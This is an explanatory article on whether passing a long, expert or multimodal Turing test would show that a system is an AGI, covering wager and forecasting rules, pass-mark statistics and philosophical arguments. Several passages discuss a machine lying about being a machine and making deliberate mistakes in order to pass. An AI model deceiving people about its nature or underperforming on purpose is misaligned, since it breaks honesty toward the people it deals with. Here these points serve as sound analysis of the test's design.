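# Would passing a multimodal Turing test make a system an artificial general intelligence?

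## What the test asks of a machine and what AGI is taken to mean

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that could handle about the same range of intellectual problems as a person, including problems nobody prepared it for. Researchers disagree about exactly what that requires, and therefore about how to recognise such a system. One old proposal is a human-comparison test, in which judges try to tell a machine's behaviour from a person's. The best known is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950. In its usual form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which.

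CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from a Cambridge research centre about an article in *Science*, reports the article's view that the field largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, though the idea behind it still shapes talk about AGI. The test is still useful in forecasting. People who bet on the arrival of AGI, or publish odds on it, need an event that outsiders can check. Several have chosen an extended Turing test, a harder version with hours of questioning, expert judges, or pictures and sound as well as text. Some of these forecasters treat a pass as the arrival of AGI, while others require more than a pass.

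### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing began his paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", with the question "Can machines think?" He replaced it with another question because he found "thinking" too hard to define, according to the encyclopedia article *Turing test*. The new question was based on a parlour game. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, describes Turing's version, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden woman and a hidden man who has been told to impersonate her, and has to decide which is the woman. Turing put a computer in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as with the man. Most later versions drop the man and the woman and pair the machine with a person who is trying to come across as a person.

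The Turing test compares a machine with a person rather than checking it against a list of things an intelligent machine should do. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004) explains why with an analogy. To find out whether something is a metre long, you hold it against an object that everyone accepts as a metre long, and if the two do not differ in the property that matters, the thing is a metre long. Comparing a machine with a person tests for intelligence in the same way, and nobody has to define intelligence first. However, someone has to decide which properties matter. Turing chose typed text to keep looks and voice out of the comparison. A test that adds images and sound puts some of these back, so its designer is making a claim about what belongs to intelligence.

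Turing also made a forecast that later writers often treat as his pass mark. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) quotes the passage word for word. *Who are you?* points out that it is a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion.

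The difference matters because the two standards are far apart. In a two-player game, a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. A judge who is right 70 per cent of the time is doing better than chance, so people would still usually identify a machine that only just fulfilled Turing's forecast. Jones and Bergen compare their results with both the 30 per cent rate of deception implied by the forecast and a more conventional 50 per cent. They also raise a statistical concern about claiming that judges cannot tell the machine from a person. An experiment can fail to find a difference that exists, especially if the experiment is small. Setting a pass mark beforehand avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the mark chosen.

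Shieber points to a simpler description of the test that Turing gave in a BBC radio discussion two years after the paper, in which the machine has to pretend to be a man by answering questions. This version has no second player. The machine has to fool a jury, whose members Turing said should not be experts on machines. Shieber argues for keeping the second player because a judge who doesn't have to choose between a machine and a person can game the test, for instance by calling everything a machine and so never mistaking a machine for a person. All of the extended tests that state a pass mark restore the human players. The most demanding of them also reverses Turing's rule against expert jurors.

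### What people mean by "AGI"

The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared nearly half a century after the Turing test. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security to describe systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could work almost anywhere that industry or an army would otherwise need a human mind. Hardly anyone adopted the term. Around 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested it afresh to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a title for a book about machines with broad abilities. The title of the book, published in 2007, distinguished its subject from "narrow" AI, such as a program that plays chess at world-champion level but can do nothing else.

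"General" thus describes the breadth of a system's abilities, so a system could be an AGI in the common sense and be no better than a competent adult at anything. Superintelligence is a matter of level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word familiar, applies it to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Forecasters also distinguish the two. Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, has a separate question on the time between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligence. In late October 2026 the estimate was 28 months, with a range from about 8 months to nearly ten years.

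A human-comparison test is poorly suited to detecting superintelligence. A machine that performed much better than a person would reveal that it was a machine, so it must keep its performance to about the human level to pass. Turing said that a machine playing his game would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because a player who always added large numbers correctly and at once would not pass for human.

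Even when AGI is not taken to mean superintelligence, its common meaning is loose enough to move forecasts by decades. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers about it in two ways. The researchers gave a 50% chance of a machine able to do any human *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of one able to do any human *occupation* only by 2116. Since occupations are made of tasks, a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the task date should not come before the occupation date. The respondents evidently understood the two wordings differently. Neither wording mentions conversation, and whether a long conversation could substitute for either criterion is a substantial question about machines.

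### Four claims about passing

People who say that a Turing test "shows" AGI may mean any of four things, and an argument that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

**Passing defines AGI.** On this claim, "AGI" means a system that can pass the test, so anyone who says a machine passed but is not an AGI is misusing the word. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record on short-range questions, adopted something close to this definition in January 2023. It defined the arrival of AGI as the moment when somebody develops a system able to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to unmask the machine and the human participants try to prove that they are human. But the group warned that judges might still be able to unmask an AGI long after its abilities and economic value had become very high, and it told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition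 rather than the letter. Anyone who grants that possibility has some other idea of AGI in mind and is using the test to approximate it. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) notes that the test has also drawn objections for decades as a definition of intelligence.

**Passing is sufficient for AGI.** On this view, being an AGI is not the same as passing the test, but any system that passes is guaranteed to be one. A single system that passed but lacked generality would refute the claim. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) reads Turing as holding this view about "intelligence" rather than "AGI". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a forerunner of the idea from Descartes, who held that no machine could have enough separate organs to act in all the contingencies of life as reason lets people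 act. If a machine would need a separate part for every kind of situation, then it should fail in open conversation, which can turn to any situation.

The claim that **passing is necessary for AGI** means that a system that fails is not an AGI. Turing did not believe that a machine had to pass his test to think. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he answered only that this worry would not matter if a machine played the game well. An AGI that will not lie is a counterexample to the claim about AGI, because it fails as soon as a judge asks whether it is a machine. In the comments on *AGI When?*, a Manifold prediction market that depends on a high-quality Turing test, one trader raises this as a practical problem, arguing that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as a pass would require.

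**Passing is evidence of AGI.** This is the weakest claim. It means that a pass should raise one's confidence that a system is an AGI, by an amount that depends on how much likelier an AGI is to pass than a lesser system. As an invented example, suppose someone is 20 per cent confident that a machine is an AGI, and that an AGI would pass 60 per cent of the time (some would be too honest or too odd to pass) and a lesser system 10 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises the confidence to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 60 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72), or 10 per cent. A test can therefore be worth running even when passing is neither sufficient nor necessary for AGI. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends mostly on how rarely lesser systems pass. If they passed half the time, a pass would raise the confidence only from 20 to 23 per cent.

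The claim that AGI means passing the test entails that passing is both sufficient and necessary for AGI. The converse does not hold, so someone can think a pass would guarantee AGI without thinking that this is what the word means. A generally intelligent machine that fails because it is honest counts against the definition and necessity, but not against sufficiency. A clever mimic with no wider ability counts against the definition and sufficiency, but would weaken a pass as evidence of AGI only if such mimics were common.

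### The rules of the extended tests

How much a pass would be worth also depends on the rules, and Turing left most of them open.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had to settle details the test leaves open when they bet on it in 2002. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass by 2029, and Kapor bet against it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, and under the rules the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. The rules, in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), require three judges and three confederates, the humans with whom the judges compare the machine (called foils in the wager). Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by text, as in instant messaging. One trial therefore includes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. The confederates must be strangers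 to the judges. Any candidate, human or machine, may invent a life history. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, chooses the judges and confederates using its best judgement, and no rule requires either group to know anything about AI.

Kapor thought a text-only test was hard enough. In his essay on the bet, *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), on KurzweilAI, he pointed out that the rules do not limit subject matter, so a judge may ask about anything in human experience, including odd connections within it. He argued that people have bodies, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit and unwritten, so a machine cannot learn it from books. A judge trying to expose the machine would ask about this knowledge. On his reasoning, a text conversation already covers sight, touch and smell, because the judge can ask about them.

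Matthew Barnett, a forecaster and AI researcher, wrote a stricter set of conditions for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means that the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours, though the conditions don't require two hours with each judge. "Informed" means that every judge and confederate has an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges and confederates do their best to make the machine lose. The test may use any media as long as they include natural language. In a passage that Manifold reproduces, Barnett says such a test would be extremely difficult for an AI without wide knowledge of the world, common sense, skill at deception and the ability to reason at least as well as people do.

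Samotsvety kept the adversarial condition and raised the standard of the human opponent. The machine has to pass against someone who answers general and specific knowledge questions better than 95 per cent of the population and who may consult experts on various topics. The definition does not specify the test's length or the media it uses.

The test with pictures and sound comes from another Metaculus question, on the date of the "first general AI system". The criteria are available in a copy on Manifold, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. They include a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files, as people do in an ordinary messaging app. The judges' instructions are to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants. Nothing requires the judges to be experts, and the criteria state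 neither a number of judges nor a pass mark. The two-hour conversation is also just one of four conditions, and a single unified system has to meet them all:

- It must reliably pass the two-hour test just described.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for humans, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or something equivalent.
- On a large set of expert questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, it must score at least 75 per cent in every subject and 90 per cent on average.
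- It must solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

"Unified" excludes a bundle of specialist programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on one of the expert questions, or name the parts of the car while it assembles the model.

| Test | Length | Judges | Confederates | Media | Pass mark |
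|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's test on Metaculus | At least two consecutive hours | Experts on AI and its failures; number open | Experts on AI and its failures; number open | Any, if natural language is allowed | At least half the judges rate the machine more human than at least 20% of confederates |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager, rules on KurzweilAI | Two hours for each judge with each candidate | Three, chosen by a committee | Three, unknown to the judges | Text only | Two of three judges call it human, and its median rank equals or beats that of two of three confederates |
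| Samotsvety | Not stated | Adversarial; number open | Top-5% human with access to experts; number open | Not stated | At least half the judges rate the machine more human than at least a third of confederates |
| Metaculus "first general AI system", copy on Manifold (one of four conditions) | Two hours | Told to ask hard questions and unmask the machine; number open | Human participants; number open | Text, images and audio files | None stated; "reliably" pass |

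The test many people imagine, with expert judges, long questioning and several modalities (kinds of input and output such as text, images or sound), combines features of different versions. Barnett's version requires expert judges, but modalities other than text are optional. The Metaculus version requires several modalities and doesn't call for experts. For the purposes of their question, the forecasters who wrote the Metaculus criteria treated passing as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and added requirements involving a robot, an examination and a programming test.

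Related forecasting questions use similar tests. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the institute's 2022 tournament also defined advanced AI in four parts. The definition kept the two-hour adversarial test, the expert questions and the programming, but replaced the model car with an Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, which the system had to learn within 100 hours of play. Metaculus also has an easier question, on the first "weakly general" AI. Its conversational condition resembles the test for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition that reserved silver for a text-only test and gold for one with sound and pictures. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, rates this condition as the hardest of the question's four because it is the only one with an opponent.

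### What the pass marks let through

In Barnett's test, each judge rates, explicitly or by implication, how human every participant seemed. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20 per cent of the human confederates. With five confederates, 20 per cent is one person, so the machine passes if at least half the judges do not rank it last of the six. Barnett gives the same example, describing it as at least half the judges naming a human as their best guess for the impostor.

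Now take ten judges and suppose that each, independently of the rest, unmasks the machine with probability 0.6. The number who fail to unmask it then follows a binomial distribution with ten trials and a probability of 0.4 in each, and the machine needs that number to be five or more:

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 5 to 10 ≈ 0.37

A machine that each expert judge has a 60 per cent chance of ranking last still passes about 37 per cent of the time, even though judges who saw no difference would rank it last only one time in six. More than half of those passes are five–five ties, which count in the machine's favour. If passing required a strict majority, the machine would pass about 17 per cent of the time.

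| Chance that each of ten judges unmasks the machine | Chance that the machine passes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (pure guessing) | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 3% |

A larger panel makes the machine much less likely to pass. If each judge has a 0.6 probability of unmasking it, its chance of passing falls to 24 per cent with twenty judges and to under 3 per cent with a hundred. These figures rest on the generous assumption that the judges' verdicts are independent. Experts on AI know the same weaknesses and will try the same tricks, so they may well succeed or fail together, in which case extra judges add less than the binomial formula suggests.

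Repeated attempts make a pass more likely, because Barnett's question closes on the first credible report of a pass and earlier failures do not count against the machine. Three separate attempts, each with a 37 per cent chance of passing, give about a 75 per cent chance of at least one pass. The Metaculus criteria for general AI have a similar weakness, since they include the word "reliably" but accept a single demonstration.

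Samotsvety's pass mark is somewhat higher. A third of five confederates rounds up to two, so half the judges must place the machine ahead of two people. The wager, which is text-only and requires no expertise of anybody, has the strictest ranking rule of the three. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of two of the three confederates. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would place in the top two of four only half the time by chance, or somewhat more often once ties count in its favour. The wager's other requirement, that at least two of the three judges call the machine human, is less strict. If each judge had a 0.6 probability of calling the machine a machine, it would still meet this requirement in 35 per cent of trials. The published rules do not specify how to combine the three or more trials of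 a session. Over three trials, the same machine would meet the requirement about 73 per cent of the time if one successful trial were enough, and about 4 per cent of the time if it needed all three. The committee would have to decide which rule applies, and that decision could determine who wins the bet.

The tests are still hard, because an AI expert who spends two hours trying to prove that he is human is difficult to outrank. But a pass under Barnett's rule would show only that expert judges did not catch the machine often enough in one trial. Arguments for AGI usually rest on the stronger claim that experts could not tell the machine from a human being.

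### Whether anyone has held such a test, and the forecasts

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that meets Barnett's conditions, the wager's, or the two-hour condition of the Metaculus question, though people have run other kinds. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes a study in which interrogators chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, or for fifteen in a replication. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports games against GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit, rather than a two-hour minimum. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a speech version, in which human evaluators judged correctly about 73 per cent of the time.

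The wager's rules provide for a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil, his representative or a committee member can call an earlier one if they secure the funding. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014 for supposedly passing a Turing test, Kurzweil did not claim the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

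The Metaculus question on general AI could close without any test. According to Manifold's copy of the criteria, instead of a direct demonstration, the developers can state confidently and credibly that an existing system meets them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote.

The newest available forecasts differ in age. Barnett (2020) also wrote the Metaculus question on the wager, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* shows a rival estimate of the same event, from traders using play money.

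| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, on Metaculus | 3 September 2027 | October 2026 | about 1,800 |
| First general AI system, on Metaculus | 8 November 2030 | October 2026 | about 1,900 |
| Barnett's test passed, on Metaculus | 10 May 2029 | October 2025 | 175 |
| Wager's test passed before 2030, Barnett's question | 85% | October 2025 | 525 |
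| Wager's test passed by end of 2029, on Manifold | 52% | November 2025 | not given |
| AGI by Samotsvety's definition | 31% by 2030; even odds by 2041 | January 2023 | 8 |
| Four-part "advanced AI", reported by Hadshar | 2060 (superforecasters); 2046 (experts) | October 2022 | about 33 and 24 |

The two oldest rows mostly record how things looked at the time. The tournament's participants made their last changes a month before ChatGPT was released. The general-AI estimate has moved quickly since then, even within the last year. An October 2025 copy of the page, attached to Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, gave June 2033, more than two and a half years later than the current estimate. The range around the current estimate is still wide, from March 2028 to October 2036.

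In October 2025, Metaculus users expected a pass on Barnett's test in May 2029 and the first general AI system in June 2033. Barnett's test requires expert judges and the general AI question does not, so if conversation were the main obstacle, the dates should be close together or in the opposite order. The four-year gap suggests that forecasters thought the general AI question's other conditions, perhaps the robot above all, would take longest. Because the two questions drew very different numbers of forecasters, this is only weak evidence that they did not regard a pass as the arrival of general AI.

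The gap between 85 and 52 per cent on the wager is harder to interpret. Both figures concern the same rules and nearly the same deadline. The gap may partly reflect different expectations of what machines will be able to do by 2029, but it may also partly reflect factors other than ability. The bet pays out only if somebody enters a machine that its makers have prepared to lie about itself for two hours at a stretch, and a committee then agrees that it passed.

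## The case that passing would be enough

If passing is sufficient for AGI, one pass settles the matter. The argument for sufficiency runs as follows:

1. A questioner who may raise any subject can put any intellectual task into a conversation.
2. A skilled questioner who wants to expose the machine, and has hours in which to do it, will find any important ability that it lacks.
3. People credit one another with intelligence on the same kind of evidence, so it would be arbitrary to ask more of a machine.
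4. A machine that passes therefore has general intelligence.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise is nearly true. A judge can ask for a proof, a translation, an opinion of a poem, or a plan for getting a piano down a spiral staircase. She can also make up a card game, explain the rules and play a few hands, which matters because an AGI should cope with problems nobody prepared it for. But a two-hour test cannot include longer tasks, such as learning a new job over three months. If that sort of learning is part of general intelligence, passing is enough only if a machine that does well at short tasks would also do well at long ones.

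For the second premise, the hours matter because a longer test gives the judge more chances to catch a failure. Suppose a machine fails a certain share of the questions that any competent adult could answer, the judge picks such questions at random, and one failure gives the machine away. The judge might get through three questions in five minutes and sixty in two hours.

| Share of questions the machine fails | Chance of surviving 3 questions | Chance of surviving 60 questions |
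|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 86% | 5% |
| 1% | 97% | 55% |

A judge who knows where AI systems tend to go wrong will do better than this. Still, more than half of these random questioners would miss a gap that affects one question in a hundred, even after two hours, and Barnett's pass mark requires a system to convince only half the judges. A pass is therefore good evidence against broad gaps but not narrow ones. That may be enough for AGI, since people have narrow gaps as well.

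The third premise comes from what philosophers call the problem of other minds. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so we infer them from behaviour. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) argued that everyone already uses some form of Turing test on everyone else, and that a machine which behaves just as people do deserves the same benefit of the doubt. He also conceded that no such test can guarantee a mind, because a machine without one might behave in the same way. This does little to weaken the argument about AGI, because AGI is a matter of what a machine can do. A machine that acts in every way as if it could do long division can do it, even though one that acts as if it were in pain might conceivably feel nothing.

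It is less clear that we judge people by their conversation alone. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, objects that we credit other people with thought first because they look human, and only then because they talk sense. Harnad himself writes in his blog post *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* that a test which also compared a machine's inner workings with ours would come closer to how we decide whether other people think.

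A short conversation is good evidence of a person's other abilities because we know how human abilities go together. Someone who can talk sensibly about a lease, for example, can usually read a bus timetable. But a machine may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so its good answers about leases are weak evidence that it can read a timetable. Anyone who argues that passing would be enough needs a reason to think that a few hours of conversation are good evidence of a machine's other abilities.

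### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2004) offered a reason to think passing would be enough in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985. He complained that people who discuss the Turing test imagine it as far smaller than it is. He treated it as a quick probe, whose items matter mainly as evidence of what must lie behind them.

Dennett compared the Turing test to a test for great cities. A city counts as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles, a kind of French fish dumpling, for lunch. The dumplings matter only as evidence. A city that offers all of these things almost certainly also has good bookshops, several theatres and a decent hospital, so the visitor doesn't have to check for them. Dennett thought conversation was similar evidence of intelligence,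 because nothing could keep up a conversation under free questioning unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

Dennett saw that a small town could cheat on a checklist meant to identify great cities by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. This works because the town knows what is on the list. An unrestricted Turing test has no list, so a system trying to cheat would have to prepare for anything a hostile judge might think of. At some point, a system prepared for that much would no longer be cheating.

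*The flawed Turing test*, a post on LessWrong, extends the worry about cheats. It argues that because the Turing test is so well known, the first machines to pass will have been built to pass it, rather than to have whatever the test was meant to measure. The post's example is Watson, the computer program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without much wider intelligence. However, the post also grants that our confidence should grow as the test gets longer and the exchanges more complex, so its objection applies mostly to short tests.

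Dennett made a similar distinction. In *Turing Tests*, a note to an early AI mailing list, Firschein (1986) reports Dennett's two conclusions: that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used", and that weakened versions of it are everywhere. Dennett later chaired the Loebner Prize committee for three years. In his foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber (2008), *Parsing the Turing Test*, he called that contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the test. His defence covers long, open tests with able judges, and it does not support inferring general intelligence from five minutes of chat.

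The same essay concludes that a computer is very unlikely ever to pass, because the task is so huge. Anyone who now expects a pass within a few years has to consider that machines may have become capable enough for the task, or that the task may be smaller than Dennett supposed. If it is smaller, a pass is weaker evidence than he thought. More conversation is unlikely to settle which explanation is right. Testing a machine that converses well on other kinds of work would help more.

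### Pictures, sound and hands

Harnad accepted Turing's reasoning but thought Turing had applied it too narrowly. People do much more than exchange typed messages. They recognise, identify, manipulate and describe things in the world. Harnad therefore proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must be able to do everything real people can do among real objects and people, in a way that is indistinguishable to a person from the way people do it.

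One of Harnad's reasons is that a model that has to reproduce only part of what people do can succeed in many wrong ways. He compares it to laws of motion that apply only to some motions of some objects. A theorist could devise any number of such laws, and most could not be extended to other motions and objects.

His other reason is the "symbol grounding problem". Someone trying to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone would find that definitions only lead to more words, unless some of those words already connect to things outside the dictionary. Harnad thought a machine's words would need the same connection, which it would get from seeing and handling objects. He knew of no species that has language but can't get about in the world, though many get about without language. He also held that a robotic test withstands John Searle's "Chinese room" argument, which is about passing a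 typed test by shuffling symbols without understanding them.

Harnad doubted that a machine could pass the typed test unless it could also pass the robotic one. If he was right, a pass in text would already be good evidence of wider abilities, such as handling objects, that no judge had tested. Language models have made this harder to believe. The first version of ChatGPT learned from text alone and could talk coherently about bicycles and kitchens. Nobody has tried Harnad's own standard, a conversation that could go on "till doomsday", but models can clearly get further on words alone than his argument suggests.

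A judge has good reason to want pictures and sound. She can send a photograph taken that morning of a jammed bicycle chain and ask which part to free first, or play a recording of a family dinner and ask who is annoyed with whom. No text the machine learned from describes that chain or that dinner, so it has to connect its words with something it sees or hears.

A test that uses files still falls well short of Harnad's test. Files let a judge examine how well a machine recognises, identifies and describes things, but not how well it manipulates them. The judge has also chosen and framed each picture, so the machine never has to decide where to look or walk round an object to see the back. Files also leave out touch, smell and balance. The Metaculus criteria for a general AI system partly fill this gap by requiring the system to build a model car with robotic hardware.

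The gap matters for sufficiency only if handling physical objects is part of general intelligence. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who helped to start the Loebner contest, disagrees with Harnad. In the introduction to their book, he and his colleagues remark that Turing "rightfully" considered sights and sounds irrelevant to whether a machine can think. The philosopher Larry Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, found Harnad's reasons for adding robotic abilities to the test unconvincing and inconsistent. Harnad maintained that no behaviour makes it even probable that a machine has a mind, so it is hard to see what testing more behaviour would add.

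Hauser's point has less force when the question is what a machine can do, because a robotic test is good evidence of robotic ability. But AGI commonly refers to ability with intellectual problems, and on that meaning it is hard to justify requiring hands, because a person paralysed from the neck down has general intelligence. Harnad answered a similar objection about blindness by saying that researchers should model the normal case before the exceptions. That is sensible advice for building a theory of the mind, but it doesn't show that a system without sight lacks generality. Adding pictures and sound to the test makes the argument that passing is enough safer, because it rules out one way a machine might pass on words alone. A body is necessary only if AGI is taken to include physical work.

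### Is language "AGI-complete"?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has a different reason for thinking that learning language also develops the other abilities that make up general intelligence. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, reports his suggestion that language is an "AGI-complete" task. The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class of problems if a method for solving it could also solve all the others. A language model learns only to predict the next word of a text, but to do that for a physics lesson or a detective story, it has to learn a good deal about physics and human motives as well as grammar. By contrast, a program can master chess without learning anything else.

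The obvious counter-evidence comes from neurology. Musser notes that people with brain damage can lose the ability to understand or speak words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so language in people is a distinct faculty. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not cleanly separate linguistic from reasoning abilities, and that they can call on other software where they are weak.

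The neurological cases weaken the sufficiency argument less than they first appear to. They show that someone can reason without language, but the argument requires only that nobody can talk well under hostile questioning without being able to reason. People who speak fluently and reason badly would threaten the argument but not refute it, because a judge in an extended test assesses the content of replies, not their fluency. If she asks for the next move in a chess position, an illegal move would expose the machine however fluent its reply. She would accept a correct move regardless of how many faculties produced it.

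So the argument doesn't depend on the claim that language is AGI-complete, only on the questions covering enough ground. The claim about language is stronger, because it treats the ability to talk as a sign of generality even when nobody has tested the other abilities. Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, which Musser describes as general though "barely articulate", and which no expert would have mistaken for a person. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, had already claimed that such models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. On that view, a machine becomes an AGI long before it could pass an extended test.

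The neurological cases do refute the claim that passing is necessary. A mathematician who has lost her language can still do mathematics, but she would fail any Turing test.

### General systems that would fail

The psychologist Robert French (1990) made the most detailed case that the test is too strict, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. In his opening parable, two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls cannot agree on what flying is, so they devise a Seagull Test. They watch a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, and certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which. The test rightly excludes soap bubbles and bullets, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds. French concluded that it tests for flight as practised by Nordic seagulls, and that the Turing test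 likewise tests for intelligence as practised by humans.

To show how an ordinary conversation could expose a highly intelligent machine, French proposed "subcognitive" questions, which draw on the web of unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. The judge prepares by putting the questions to a sample of people the day before and averaging their answers. During the test she puts the same questions to both candidates, and picks as human whichever comes closer to the averages. French gave several kinds of question:

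- **Word recognition.** People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". The judge times both candidates on a set of words and non-words and compares the pattern of delays.
- **Invented names.** How plausible, from 0 to 10, is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear? Most English speakers find the first dreadful and the second rather sweet, because "Flugly" calls up "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly".
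- **Odd categories.** The judge asks for a rating of dry leaves as hiding places, or of radios as musical instruments. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but anyone who played in a heap of them as a child will make the connection. French guessed at a rating of about 4 out of 10.

French argued that such questions could not be banned as unfair on the grounds that they have little to do with intelligence, because nobody could reliably distinguish them from fair ones. Rating leaves as hiding places looks like an ordinary question that calls for some thought, and any broad set of questions will include many whose answers depend on the same associations. He believed that only something that had experienced the world as people do could answer them all as people do. He also complained that the test does not measure degrees of intelligence, though a dog evidently has more of it than a spider.

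French said he believed that a machine that passed would necessarily be intelligent, so he was disputing the test's usefulness, not its sufficiency. In a later paper, *Peeking Behind the Screen*, he compares it to a Rock Test that certifies people as strong if they can lift a rock of many tonnes. Anyone who passed would certainly be strong, but nobody will pass, so the test cannot sort the strong from the weak. He used the same reasoning against Harnad, arguing in the paper's abstract that if the typed test is already too hard for anything but a near copy of a human being, there is no need for a harder one. By 2012 he had given up on imitation as a goal, and in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* he recommended computers that interact with people without imitating them (French, 2012).

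The weak point in French's case is his belief that a machine would need to have lived a human life to answer his questions. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, the computer scientist Peter Turney (2001) had a simple program answer a sample of them using statistics on which words occur together in a large collection of text. He concluded that a computer with no body can answer subcognitive questions. If Turney is right, the test is less strict than French feared, and a pass is less far-fetched. A pass would also be weaker evidence that the machine's intelligence resembles ours, since a program can rate "Flugly" correctly without the experience of having a teddy bear. It would still be evidence of breadth, because the case for breadth doesn't depend on those questions.

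Other general systems would fail for reasons unrelated to associations. An AGI that will not lie about being a machine would fail, for example. An AGI that calculates far better than people would have to make deliberate mistakes, as Turing suggested. Making them convincingly takes an extra skill, because the machine has to predict how long a person would take over a sum and which mistakes a person would make, as well as calculate the answer.

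In the comments on the Manifold market, one trader recalls a suggestion that Kapor would violate the spirit of his bet with Kurzweil if he claimed victory because a machine was not "dumb enough" to pass. The trader disagrees, because he thinks Turing deliberately biased the test against machines so that a pass would leave no room for doubt. Dennett saw the test similarly. In a passage that Firschein quotes, he says that Turing intended it as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", strong enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic.

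A general machine could fail the test because it is honest, calculates too fast or has never hidden in dry leaves. These cases count only against the claim that passing is necessary for AGI, because an argument against sufficiency would need a machine that passes and is not general. Samotsvety's caveat that "AGI could be unmasked long after its economic value and capabilities are very high" is also compatible with passing being sufficient. If passing is sufficient but not necessary, AGI will have arrived by the date of the first pass, possibly years earlier, so a forecast of the first pass is a forecast of the latest date AGI could arrive.

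## The objection that a system could pass without intelligence

Nobody has published a full extended test, so critics who deny that passing is sufficient for AGI have mostly had to imagine systems that pass without being general. Some of these systems could never exist, and others would lack understanding but not ability. How much each one matters for AGI depends on these differences.

### Block's machine

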